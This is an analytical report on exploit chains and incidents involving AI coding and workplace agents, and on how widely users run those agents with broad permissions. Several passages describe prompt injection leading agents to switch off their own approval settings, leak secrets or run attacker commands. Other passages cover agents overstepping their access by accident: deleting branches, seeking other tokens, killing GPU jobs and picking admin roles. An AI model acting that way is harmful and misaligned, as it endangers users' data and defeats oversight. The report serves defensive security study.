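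The chain began when instructions in a source file, web page, GitHub issue or tool output led the agent to edit its own configuration. The edit did no damage and needed no approval, but it turned off confirmation for all later actions. The agent could then run commands on the developer's computer. In the demonstration it opened the calculator, a common harmless way to show that an attacker can run code. A further test connected the computer to a server from which an attacker could control it.

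A prompt before each file edit would have stopped this chain at its first harmful step, but developers would also have had to answer one for every routine edit. Storing the approval settings where the agent cannot write would have been less disruptive. The blog also warned about other files in a project folder, including the configuration of other coding agents. A developer who uses two agents may therefore be exposed if one can loosen the other's rules.

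Embrace The Red reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft was already tracking it and fixed it in the August security updates. Claude Code's auto mode also exempts most project edits from review, so the choice of which files still require review is very important.

A year later, Zenity found that an attacker could get an entire agent built with approvals already turned off. The flaw was in ChatGPT's workspace agents, which OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) describes as shared agents that can work on schedules, use connected apps and "ask for approval when needed". An employee creates one by describing it to a builder agent in conversation. The employee normally chooses a template, connects tools, decides which actions need approval, tests the result and publishes it.

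Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 1* shows how a single link could create an autonomous agent. The link led to OpenAI's real website and carried instructions for the agent builder, which started following them as soon as the page opened. Zenity classed this as cross-site request forgery, a long-known web attack in which a link makes the victim's browser send a request the victim never intended, with the victim's login attached.

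The victim had to be signed in, have access to workspace agents, and have connected at least one service such as Outlook, Slack or Google Drive. Because the victim had already authorised these connectors, no new consent screen appeared. The builder attached the connectors to the new agent and switched off the approvals that Outlook's write actions require by default. It then published the agent and ran it in preview mode, where it acted on the victim's real accounts.

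The builder also set up twelve hourly schedules, five minutes apart, so the agent ran 288 times a day. On each run it checked the victim's inbox for new instructions from the attacker. One click therefore gave the attacker lasting access, and they could direct the agent and receive its results by ordinary email.

In Zenity's tests, described in The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*, the agent mapped the organisation's people, projects and recurring meetings, and found a merger document and a list of employees with their pay. It found a database password in Slack and emailed it to the attacker. It also sent colleagues Teams messages in the victim's name, directing them to a login page that the attacker controlled. Those colleagues would have had little reason to suspect the messages, which came from a real account inside the company.

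Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June by removing the part of the link that carried the instructions. This closed the entry point but does not by itself fix the deeper cause Zenity identified, which was that plain-language instructions to the builder could change approval policies and schedules. An attacker who found another way to send instructions to the builder might still be able to switch off approvals, unless only a person can change them, on a screen outside the conversation.

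### Reasonable approvals that combined into a leak

Software projects often run automated jobs whenever someone proposes a change or opens an issue. These build pipelines, known as CI/CD, test code and publish new versions, so they often hold valuable credentials. Some now use an agent to triage issues or review changes, with no person present to answer an approval prompt.

In 2026 Elad Meged of Novee Security attacked three such agents, made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that he tested them in their default configurations on the vendors' own repositories. Customer misconfiguration therefore could not explain the flaws. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that a single untrusted GitHub issue could compromise an automated workflow.

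Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes an exploit chain against Anthropic's Claude Code Action, which runs Claude Code inside GitHub's pipelines. A stranger files a bug report asking for some commands to be run. The harness approves a command because it looks safe, and the workflow publishes the output by default. "Neither decision is wrong alone," Meged said. But the approved command can read a secret, and publishing its output in the public thread reveals that secret to everyone.

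Rules that judge one call at a time have this weakness. The label "read-only" correctly describes what the command does to the computer, but it doesn't cover where the output goes next. Meged wants harnesses to check again when a later stage uses the output, instead of relying on the earlier label. Keeping secrets out of any job that reads issues filed by strangers would also have stopped the theft, because the agent would have had no credentials to reveal.

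After Anthropic fixed the first vulnerability, Meged found another, then a third after the next patch, and in the last round he was still recovering secrets. He said he could tell from each patch where the boundary had moved and so where to look next. He criticized the bounty system because it lets a vendor pay for one bug after another and treat each as closed without changing the design that links them. He did not consider the fixes careless, since each one closed the specific hole, and Anthropic paid him a bounty every round.

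OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes two flaws in Google's agent, Gemini CLI. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* lists the same advisory as CVE-2026-12537. One flaw was that Gemini CLI automatically trusted its working folder when it ran unattended, whereas in interactive use a person had to mark the folder as trusted before the program loaded settings from it. An outsider who proposes a code change can decide what is in that folder, so an attacker could plant settings that ran code on the pipeline's machine.

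The other flaw affected Gemini CLI's version of full bypass mode. An operator could combine this mode with a list of permitted commands, and Google recommended a strict list for workflows that triage issues from the public. But in bypass mode the program ignored the limits on which commands could run, so permitting one harmless command permitted every command. An attacker could then plant text in an issue that led the agent to run any command the attacker chose, even if the operator had set a strict list.

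Google fixed both flaws in Gemini CLI version 0.39.1 and in a corresponding preview release, and OSV published the advisory on 24 April 2026. Unattended runs now require the folder to be explicitly marked as trusted, and the list of permitted commands now applies in bypass mode. Google's GitHub integration installs the newest version by default, but a workflow that specifies an older one remains exposed until its owner updates it. The advisory warns that some workflows may stop working properly without an obvious error. A hurried operator could mark the folder as trusted without checking who can write to it, which would bring back much of the original risk.

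In OpenAI's case, a workflow ran the company's Codex agent twice in the same workspace. The earlier run handled untrusted text and could leave instructions in a file, which the later run loaded as trusted and with more privileges. Witts reports that OpenAI separated the two runs into isolated jobs. This is a stronger fix than relying on the later run to detect suspicious instructions, because the attacker's file no longer reaches it.

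By August 2026 the vendors had patched all the flaws Meged reported, according to Witts. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* reports that no one had confirmed widespread exploitation when Meged disclosed them.

One researcher found the same weakness in three products, so part of the pattern could come from what he was looking for. But other teams have independently reported similar results, using text on GitHub to attack several vendors' agents. SecurityWeek reports that researchers hijacked agents associated with Claude Code Security Review, Gemini CLI Action and GitHub Copilot through malicious GitHub comments. Checkmarx's *Last Week in AppSec for 26 February 2026* (2026) describes work by Orca Security, which hid instructions in a GitHub issue. When a developer opened a Codespace, GitHub's online workspace, from that issue, Copilot automatically loaded the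 instructions and could follow them.

### One flaw scored with and without approval prompts

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension through which Claude reads web pages and acts on them using accounts the user has already signed in to. In July 2026 The Hacker News reported that another extension could start tasks in Claude for Chrome by imitating the user's click, if it could run scripts on Claude's website. The attacker therefore needed a malicious extension in the victim's browser, or control of a legitimate one. Researchers scored the flaw in two approval modes, which allows a direct comparison between them.

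In late April the security company LayerX had shown that other extensions could control the assistant. In May Anthropic limited outside requests to nine fixed tasks, so the attacker could not choose what the task said. This was an improvement, but three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. By default, Claude asked the user for approval before reading anything, but in the optional "Act without asking" mode the task ran silently.

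Manifold Security found the flaw and scored it 7.7 out of 10 with the approval box and 9.6 without it. The company demonstrated that a simulated click could start a task. The Hacker News describes how Claude could then read the accounts, but it doesn't describe a step that sends their contents to the attacker, so this chain is less complete than AgentForger.

Both scores follow the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which calculates a number from 0 to 10 based on how an attack works and what damage it can do. The Gemini CLI advisory is scored 10.0 under version 3 of the system. The attacker can work over a network, needs no difficult conditions, existing privileges or user action, and can affect systems beyond the vulnerable program. The possible damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability is high. If the attack required a user to act and nothing else changed, the score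 would be 9.6.

These questions don't cover how often attacks happen or succeed. In version 3.1, the formula gives user interaction a fixed weight of 0.85 if no user has to act and 0.62 if one does, however often users refuse malicious tasks. The 1.9-point gap in the Claude for Chrome scores therefore reflects Manifold's judgement that the flaw is less severe when a person must approve the task. It does not measure the share of attacks that the approval prompt stops.

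An approval prompt can protect users only if they answer it themselves. *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that researchers at Forever Security bypassed the approval prompts in Dispatch, a separate Claude feature. According to the article, Anthropic had told the researchers it would retire Dispatch, but in November they said the flaw was still exploitable.

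Manifold reported the Claude for Chrome flaw on 21 May 2026. Anthropic acknowledged it the next day, then closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under LayerX's finding. The Hacker News examined version 1.0.80, released on 7 July, and confirmed that the extension still accepted simulated clicks. No patch was available as of 14 July.

Anthropic has since made automatic approval the default in the extension, which it released on all its paid plans on 26 August, as @IT's *Claudeがブラウザを自律操作する「Claude in Chrome」一般提供* reports. A classifier compares each proposed action with the user's request and blocks those that do not match. Users can still choose manual approval. Clubic's *Sur Chrome, Claude Cowork peut désormais lire et interagir avec vos onglets* presents the new check as Anthropic's response after the unpatched flaws became public, but reports no change to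 how the extension handles clicks.

This check may do little against a faked click. If another extension fakes a request to go through the user's mail, reading the mail matches the request. The classifier is better suited to hostile text on a web page, which tries to divert the agent from what the user wanted. Manifold scored one mode in which the user decided whether to approve actions and another in which nobody did. Its scores don't cover the new default, in which a model decides.

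### Limits of the evidence

Researchers choose products where they expect to find vulnerabilities, and vendors pay them for attacks that work. Few researchers publish their failed attempts. The blog Embrace The Red is a partial exception. It reports that a version of the Copilot attack using invisible text worked several times, but also that such text is often very unreliable and that models commonly refuse it. Accounts of the other chains mostly describe a success without giving the number of attempts, so a success rate cannot be calculated.

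These cases do not show how many customers were exposed. Meged used default settings, so other organisations probably had the same weakness, but many would have changed their settings or kept secrets out of the affected jobs. The demonstrations also do not show how often criminals have used these chains, although attackers have harmed real users through some of the same links in them.

Newer models would probably resist some of the older attacks, because the GitHub MCP, EchoLeak, ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent and Copilot chains all depended on a model following planted text. Better models would not fix other flaws. AgentForger's builder received the attacker's words as if its own user had written them. The Gemini CLI attack that SecurityWeek describes involved no prompt injection or model decision, and Manifold's attack worked with all three Claude models the extension offered.

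The disclosure dates give some idea of how long a known flaw can stay open. OpenAI took four days to fix AgentForger and about three months to fix ZombieAgent. Microsoft took about six weeks to fix the Copilot flaw, and the Claude for Chrome flaw was still open 54 days after Manifold reported it. These periods exclude the time before the researchers found each flaw, when an attacker could also have found it.

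### Links that recur

The exploit chains share many links, even across different products and vendors. Several chains appear in more than one row of the table below, because breaking any necessary link stops the chain.

| Link in the chain | Where researchers demonstrated it | Control that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Text or files from a stranger enter the agent's working material | GitHub MCP server, EchoLeak, ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent, GitHub Copilot, all three build-pipeline agents | Keep untrusted material out of runs that hold private data or secrets |
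| The software treats an attacker's request as the user's own | AgentForger, Claude for Chrome | Confirm with the user, outside the attacker's reach, before starting |
| Access granted for earlier work remains available | GitHub MCP server, ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent, AgentForger | Give each task only the accounts and data it needs |
| The agent can change its own approval settings | GitHub Copilot, AgentForger | Let only a person change them, in a place where the agent cannot write |
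| The harness does not enforce a limit that the operator set | Gemini CLI | Apply the same permission rules in every mode, and test them in unattended runs |
| A later stage trusts what an earlier stage produced or loaded | Claude Code Action, Gemini CLI, Codex | Isolate the stages and check the material again before using it |
| Data leaves through an ordinary output, such as a comment, an image or an email | GitHub MCP server, EchoLeak, AgentFlayer, Claude Code Action, AgentForger | Restrict destinations, and check what the output contains |
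| The attack continues after the first run | ZombieAgent, AgentForger | Require a person to approve new schedules and lasting changes to what the agent remembers |

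## Incidents that caused real damage

In February 2026 someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised release of Cline, an open-source coding agent. The theft probably began with a second agent, which triaged Cline's bug reports. That agent worked much like the one in the triage example, except that it could run shell commands and no maintainer was watching it.

### The Cline release, step by step

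On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an automated job that ran Claude on every new GitHub issue. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the job by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands inside it. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) is the company's own account of what followed.

The triage job could read the GitHub repository and write to issues, but it could not change code, so a reviewer who checked only its permissions would have seen little risk. However, it shared a cache (files saved from one run for reuse in later runs) with the job that published Cline's nightly test builds. Someone who could run code in the triage job could replace cached files, and the nightly job would then load them while it held Cline's publishing credentials.

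The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this path to Cline on 1 January 2026. He had tested the first step on his own copy of the repository, and *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) reports that Claude followed the planted instructions in every attempt. He followed up three times over the next five weeks, but Cline did not act. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the triage job within 30 minutes.

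An attacker had probably targeted Cline before Khan published his post. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) used a public archive of GitHub activity to recover a deleted issue from 28 January, twelve days before the post. Its title contained instructions modelled on Khan's tests, which he had run in a public repository. The attacker closed the issue about five minutes after opening it and changed the title to "user error". Khan later noticed suspicious failures in Cline's nightly job between 31 January and 3 February.

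On 10 February an anonymous sender told Khan that they had working credentials for two places where Cline published software. One was npm, the registry JavaScript developers install packages from. Khan passed the warning on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every old token, but its staff had deleted the wrong npm token. They had checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but it did not list the exposed one. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish Cline 2.3.0. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later.

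| Date | Step | What it gave the attacker | Control that would have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline gives the triage agent a shell and opens it to all GitHub users | A way to turn text into running code | Tools that only read files and handle issues |
| 28 January 2026 | A stranger opens an issue with instructions in its title | Probably, code running in the triage job | The same tool limits, or a person approving each command |
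| By about 31 January | The nightly job loads altered files from the cache | Access to the publishing credentials | No shared cache for jobs that hold secrets |
| 9 February | Cline deletes the wrong npm token | More time to use the stolen one | A test that the old token no longer works |
| 17 February | The attacker publishes version 2.3.0 | Software installed on developers' machines | Short-lived credentials that only the official release job can obtain |

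The agent played a small part. If the reconstruction is right, it read a title and ran an installation command. An ordinary weakness in the build system then exposed the credentials, and the attacker published the release without any agent's help. Cline's production release process required a maintainer's approval, but the attacker could bypass it because the token worked directly with npm.

Cline published its nightly and production versions under one npm package name, and npm tied the token to the package. The attacker could therefore use a token meant for test builds to publish to every user of the command-line tool. Khan recommended a separate package for nightly builds, with a token that worked only there. This would have limited the damage even if every earlier step had succeeded. A backup would not have helped, because the attacker deleted nothing.

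The altered release installed OpenClaw, the open-source agent, on users' machines and was otherwise identical to the previous version. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. This doesn't establish that 4,000 developer machines were compromised, because one machine can download a package several times and automated builds download packages too. The download estimate is plausible, though. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* quotes the security company Socket's figure of around 90,000 downloads in a usual week for Cline, which is about 4,300 in eight hours.

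Cline calls the impact low because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the company found no sign that anyone took user data. Bargury objects to the low rating, and he has a point about the access, though not about the harm. An attacker could have used the same token to deliver malware, and the nightly job also held credentials for Cline's editor extension, which had passed 5 million installs. Cline replaced those credentials on 9 February, and its later audit found no unauthorised release of the extension.

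The stolen token and the unauthorised release are not in dispute, but the first step in the chain is the least certain. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have used the triage job but does not show that this attacker did, and Khan calls it the most obvious path rather than a proven one. Bargury is highly confident in his account and thinks the attacker was a bug hunter giving a demonstration, but he could not recover the code the attacker had deleted.

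### Nx: malware that used developers' own agents

Six months earlier, attackers had compromised Nx, a set of software-building tools with about 6 million installs a week, through an ordinary software flaw that involved no AI model. According to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, an automated job checked the titles of proposed code changes and passed each title to a shell in a way that let the shell run commands hidden in it.

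OSV's *MAL-2025-41436* (2025) reproduces Nx's security advisory, which uses US Eastern time. The Nx team added the faulty job on 21 August 2025, and someone pointed out the flaw on X that night. The next day the team removed the job from the main branch, but older branches still contained it. On 24 August an attacker used one of those branches to start the publishing job with altered code and steal Nx's npm token. The malicious packages appeared at 6:32 p.m. on 26 August.

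npm removed the main package at 10:44 p.m., but two smaller ones stayed up until 6:20 the next morning, nearly twelve hours after publication. Strumpflohner's figure of four hours of exposure is right only for the main package. As at Cline, the worst damage came after the maintainers thought they had fixed the vulnerability.

When a developer installed an infected package, the malware in it collected passwords and tokens and posted them in a public repository under the developer's GitHub account. It also looked for command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with approvals turned off and prompted it to list files that might hold secrets. The malware was already running with the developer's access, so it could give the agent this task directly instead of relying on the agent to read planted text.

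The malware's ordinary code did most of the damage, and the AI agents added little. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that more than 1,700 users had secrets leaked publicly, and that the leaks contained over 2,000 unique, verified secrets. About half the victims had at least one of the AI tools. The AI search succeeded in under a quarter of cases, and the 20,000 or so files it led to contained fewer than 100 unique working secrets. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* found a similar success rate by another measure. The AI tools produced the requested list on 95 (26%) of the 366 systems where the malware targeted them.

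The AI search found little for several reasons. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Almost a quarter of Gemini's runs failed because it was restricted to the project folder by default, and some copies of Claude Code would not start in bypass mode because nobody had yet accepted that mode. Other runs failed because the user had no credit left, and some returned only harmless files from Nx's own folder. The low yield was therefore partly luck, and it reflects the tools available in August 2025. Better agents might refuse more often, but they would also be better at finding secrets when they complied.

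A developer's habit of approving each action offered little protection here, because the malware set the approval mode. A sandbox that the malware could not switch off would have been more useful, but only against the AI search. The malware could also read tokens without the AI, so keeping fewer credentials on the machine, with narrower access, would have helped more than a sandbox.

According to Wiz, attackers caused a second round of losses by using the stolen GitHub tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public. These came from at least 480 accounts, and one organisation had over 700 exposed. Almost 90% of the leaked tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub had taken down the first repositories, and the share fell to about 5% only after GitHub revoked tokens in bulk. The size of the loss depended on how many repositories each token could open and how long it stayed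 valid, and backups could not undo the exposure.

An approval prompt before release could have changed the outcome. Nx now requires a person to confirm each publication with a second authentication factor, and it no longer accepts npm tokens for publishing. Prompts are more promising for releases than for every shell command, because releases are rare and the person knows whether one is due. According to Strumpflohner, the team's critical mistake was letting anyone who got into the repository publish to npm.

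Automatic installation also increased the damage. Nx's extension for the editor VS Code fetched the newest version of Nx whenever it started, just to check the version number. Some people therefore ran the malware by opening their editor, even though none of their projects used Nx.

### Amazon Q: a destructive prompt that failed

TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* reports that on 13 July 2025 an outsider added code to Amazon Q's VS Code extension, which had nearly one million installs. The code included a prompt telling the agent to delete files and cloud resources. Amazon unknowingly published it on 17 July and released a clean version on 24 July.

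The attack apparently destroyed nothing. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, the planted code ran when the extension started, but a syntax error stopped it from successfully calling the Amazon Q agent, so the agent never received the instructions. It might have refused them, as Claude refused some of the Nx requests.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) identifies an "inappropriately scoped" GitHub token in the extension's build settings. A token without write access to the source code would have kept the prompt out. A careful reviewer might also have caught the change in the four days before the release. If the planted code had worked, the loss would have depended on the cloud credentials on each developer's machine and on whether the developer had backups that those credentials could not delete.

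### Accidents with the same access

Agents have misused the same kinds of access when nobody was attacking them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists three incidents from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of the code) from a shared server. In another, it uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. In the third, it tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, against a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to an overeager model taking initiative its user had not intended.

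Different controls would have helped in each case. Deleted branches can usually be restored if someone else still has a copy, so a backup would limit that loss. A backup would not help with the uploaded token, which the engineer would have to revoke. A credential limited to a test database would have stopped the attempted migrations, however the agent understood its task. An approval prompt might have prevented any of these incidents, but only if the user noticed the important detail, such as the word "remote" in a command to delete branches.

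Anthropic also gives examples, adapted from the log, of what its automated reviewer should block. In one, an agent gets a login error and searches the machine's settings and configuration files for other tokens. In another, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent picks the job with the closest name, which could belong to someone else. Because the examples are adapted, they are better evidence of the kinds of mistake Anthropic's staff saw than of exactly what happened.

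In announcing its new default mode, Anthropic described three further actions that the reviewer had stopped inside the company:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.
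- A user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

These accidents matter for exploit chains because the outside service responds to the credential and the request, regardless of why the agent made it. If a confused agent can stop hundreds of GPUs, an attacker who steers the same agent can try to do the same. An accident therefore shows that the agent's access allows at least that much damage. It doesn't show how easily an attacker could steer the agent. An attacker would also probably look for a more valuable target than one hit by mistake.

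The accidents also show that an agent's reach can be wider than its user thinks. The maintainer in the triage example might give her agent a token for only the public repository, but if the agent looks for other tokens after an error, it could use any credential it can read. An administrator who has listed the ways data can leave may not have considered that an agent might use a public code-sharing site in place of an internal drive. An attacker could benefit from such improvisation without planning for it. If the reviewer had approved the administrative role, anyone who later stole that role's credential would have had access to the whole cloud account.

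Agents have also deleted company databases with no attacker involved, in the Replit case in July 2025 and at PocketOS in 2026. An agent can do this only if it holds a credential that permits deletion. If the agent could access only a test copy, the same mistake would take a few minutes to fix. If the agent needs the live database, the backups should require a different credential, or one mistaken run could delete them as well.

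### Who reports incidents, and what they leave out

Most of these details come from the companies involved, which know the most about what happened but have reputations to protect. Even sincere early statements can be wrong. Cline told Khan on 11 February that its users did not need to do anything, then corrected this six days later. Anthropic chose which actions to publish in an article promoting its reviewer, and did not list comparable actions that the reviewer had missed. The cloud service might also have refused some of the blocked actions anyway.

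Many victims don't know they were attacked. Wiz contacted more than 50 major organisations affected by the Nx attack after attackers had posted their secrets in public, and the vast majority said this was the first they had heard of it. If an agent sends one file to the wrong place, the incident is much less likely to be recorded, and a company that restores a deleted table from a backup has little reason to announce the deletion.

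The accounts also don't include the number of safe runs, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. Cline's triage job was open to the public for 50 days, but Cline has not published how many issues the job handled in that time or how many contained hostile instructions. Anthropic also has not published how many sessions its log covers.

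## How widely agents run with broad permissions

Companies that run or monitor agents have some of the data missing from incident reports, including how often users approve actions, which permission rules they save and what their agents can access. These data measure exposure, meaning how many agents could do damage if an attacker steered them or they made a mistake, rather than how many attacks occurred.

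### Approval rates

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. In March it had reported 93%. If the two figures measure the same thing, the share of prompts users reject fell from 7% to 3% in five months. But Anthropic does not say which users or weeks either figure covers. A different mix of users, a model that proposes fewer bad actions, or a new way of counting could each explain the change.

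A high approval rate could mean that users are careless or that most requests are safe. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A user who reads every prompt and rejects only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%, and a user who approves everything unread would approve 100%. Real users reject 3%, thirty times the careful user's rate, so most of their rejections would have to be for other reasons, such as the agent taking a clumsy approach. The 3% figure therefore doesn't show how many of the dangerous requests users reject, which could be all or none.

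Anthropic concedes that most permission prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that many users approve them by reflex. It points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The contrast suggests that users read plans, but it is weaker evidence that they don't read prompts, because a plan gives them much more to disagree with. A developer may reject a plan because she prefers another design, but she has little reason to reject a request to run the tests. Anthropic's experiment, in which paid testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands, is better evidence of inattention.

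Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has an automated reviewer that is also called Auto-review and is now the default for new users. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports that it blocks about 4% of the actions it sees and that about 7% of chats in this mode have at least one interruption. Claude Code's users reject a similar share of prompts, 3%, but they may be stopping entirely different actions. The block rate also depends on the policy; some of Cursor's enterprise customers previously had about 40% of actions blocked.

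### Saved rules and bypass mode

Approval rates leave out every action that ran without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created an allow rule for shell commands as of June 2026. Anthropic says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, which permit nearly as much. It doesn't make clear whether these two percentages are of all active users or only of those who have created a rule. It also says the 49.5% share is growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. That pace must be recent, since a year of it would have added more than 50 points, which is more than the entire share.

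Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had, at least once, either used bypass mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. That figure is a better guide to everyday use, though a small group of heavy users could account for many of those sessions. It also excludes sessions in which the user switched to bypass mode later.

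These figures predate the change of default in August 2026. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules but leaves them in the settings file, so they apply again when the user switches to another mode. Users who had already chosen a different default keep it unless they accept a prompt to switch. The new default may therefore have had the least effect on people who had chosen bypass mode.

### Experienced users

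People let Claude Code run without manual approval more often as they use it more. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. The data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so users who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to skip approvals from the start, in which case experience explains only part of the difference.

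Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic thinks they have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Working this way is sensible for catching coding mistakes but protects less against an exploit chain. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Suspected attacks are not among the common reasons Anthropic lists. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and the triage agent could post its comment in a moment, so the maintainer would have to be watching at exactly the right time to stop it.

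The same study sampled 998,481 tool calls from businesses and developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models. About 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common in complex work (67% of calls) than in the simplest tasks (87%).

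These reassuring numbers rely on Claude's classifications, and Anthropic found that Claude often reported human involvement where there was none. Even 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 irreversible actions. More seriously for exploit chains, Anthropic could not reconstruct sequences of calls and had to judge each call in isolation, so every step of the triage leak could be classified as low-risk.

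### Settings files that developers published

UpGuard (2026), a company that sells tools for finding security risks, looked at saved permissions from outside. It collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public GitHub repositories. Each file lists the actions that the agent may take in one project without asking. UpGuard found many rules that allow a command with any arguments at all:

| What the rule allows | Share of files | What the agent could then do without asking |
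|---|---|---|
| A file-search tool | 29.0% | Find files, and also start other programs through the tool |
| Deleting files | 22.2% | Permanently remove files and folders |
| A web transfer tool | 21.3% | Download from or upload to any address |
| Pushing code | 19.7% | Send changes to a shared repository |
| Python | 14.5% | Run any Python program |
| Node.js | 14.4% | Run any JavaScript program |
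| A shell | 2.6% | Run any command |

Only 1.1% of the files contained a deny rule. UpGuard warns that an attacker could combine these permissions to download malicious code, run it and push it into other projects. It does not report how many files allowed all three steps, but a rule that allows any Python program to run permits all of them. At least 14.5% of the files therefore allowed the whole sequence, provided the developer's machine had network access and a credential that could push.

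The files are a poor sample of Claude Code users. Developers normally keep these files out of shared repositories, so the ones who publish them may be less careful or working on hobby projects. A developer who never saved a rule may have no such file to publish. Both effects would make broad permissions look more common than they are. The count of deny rules is probably too low, because administrators can set rules centrally and those would not appear in a project's local file.

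UpGuard said in a press release on 4 February that one in five developers have given coding agents unrestricted power to delete files. That claim goes further than the company's data, because the study counted published files and one developer can publish several. The release also advertises UpGuard's product for detecting risky settings, which gives the company a reason to present the figures dramatically but does not make the underlying counts wrong.

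Anthropic's 48% seems more likely to be a share of the users who had created a shell rule than of all active users. That would mean about 24% of all active users had a rule for a shell or an interpreter. If the figure were 48% of all active users, nearly everyone among the 49.5% with any shell rule would have a very broad one. In UpGuard's sample, at most 31.5% of files allowed Python, Node.js or a shell, and that maximum assumes no file allowed more than one of them. The comparison is rough because UpGuard's files are older and Anthropic may count other interpreters too.

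Auto mode does not necessarily remove all the broad rules that UpGuard found. Anthropic says auto mode sets aside rules that allow blanket shell access, interpreters and package-manager commands that run code, but it does not mention file deletion. It also says that any such list will be incomplete.

### Agents that use an employee's credentials

Claude Code's settings cover what an agent does on a developer's machine, but many workplace agents run inside online services, where what they can reach depends on the account they use. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it* describes *AI Adoption in Practice 2026*, a report by Nudge Security, which monitors how companies use online services. Among Nudge Security's customers with at least one agent, the median organisation had seven, and about 44% had more than ten.

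Some platforms give an agent its own account, but agents often use the OAuth grant or API key of the employee who created them. An agent built by a sales manager can then reach everything the manager can. The service's logs also record the agent's actions under the manager's name, so an investigator would struggle to tell whether the manager or the agent had exported a customer list.

Nudge Security's customers pay for this kind of monitoring, so they may have more agents than other companies, or may manage them better. The article says that agents "often" use their creator's credentials but gives no percentage. The general risk from long-lived grants is well established, though. In the 2025 Salesloft Drift breach, attackers stole OAuth tokens that customers had granted to an AI chat tool and used them to take data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts. The attackers used the tokens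 directly, so they did not need to mislead an agent.

### Connectors that change after approval

PromptArmor, a company that sells connector monitoring, tracked 2,517 Claude and ChatGPT connectors from mid-May to the end of June 2026. Its paper *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* reports that 931 of them, or 37%, changed in some way. Many of the changes had nothing to do with permissions. For example, the companies behind the connectors rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions, and a rewrite may only make an explanation clearer. The paper therefore doesn't support the July headline that the Russian news site SecurityLab based on it, which said that the permissions of a third of the connectors had changed in six weeks.

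Far fewer connectors asked for wider access. PromptArmor counted 86 new OAuth scopes, and its examples show that Slack added 33, Brex 16 and Dropbox 8. If the examples and the total were counted the same way, at most 32 connectors requested a new scope, or about 1.3%. Only 21 connectors went from read-only to being able to create, edit or delete content. PromptArmor's figure of one change every 9 minutes covers 2,517 connectors, so each connector changed only once every 16 days on average, and 63% did not change at all.

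But these narrow counts leave out connectors that could already write and then became more powerful. During the study, Dropbox's connector went from 8 tools to 24. The number that could write rose from 3 to 10, and the number marked destructive from 0 to 4. Overall, companies added 1,686 tools to existing connectors, and OpenAI had flagged 196 of the ChatGPT tools among them as destructive. PromptArmor does not report how many connectors gained at least one new tool that could write, so the share that became more powerful is somewhere between about 1% and 37%.

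A user's approval of a connector can become outdated because the company behind it can later change the connector's tools. If the existing token already covers a new operation, the outside service doesn't need to request consent again. PromptArmor says that changes rarely come with a notice or a new consent request. Suppose the maintainer connected a chat service when its tools could only read messages, but her token also allowed deletion. If an update later added a deletion tool, her agent could use it without any new grant from her. Approval prompts and administrators' limits on individual actions might still stop the agent.

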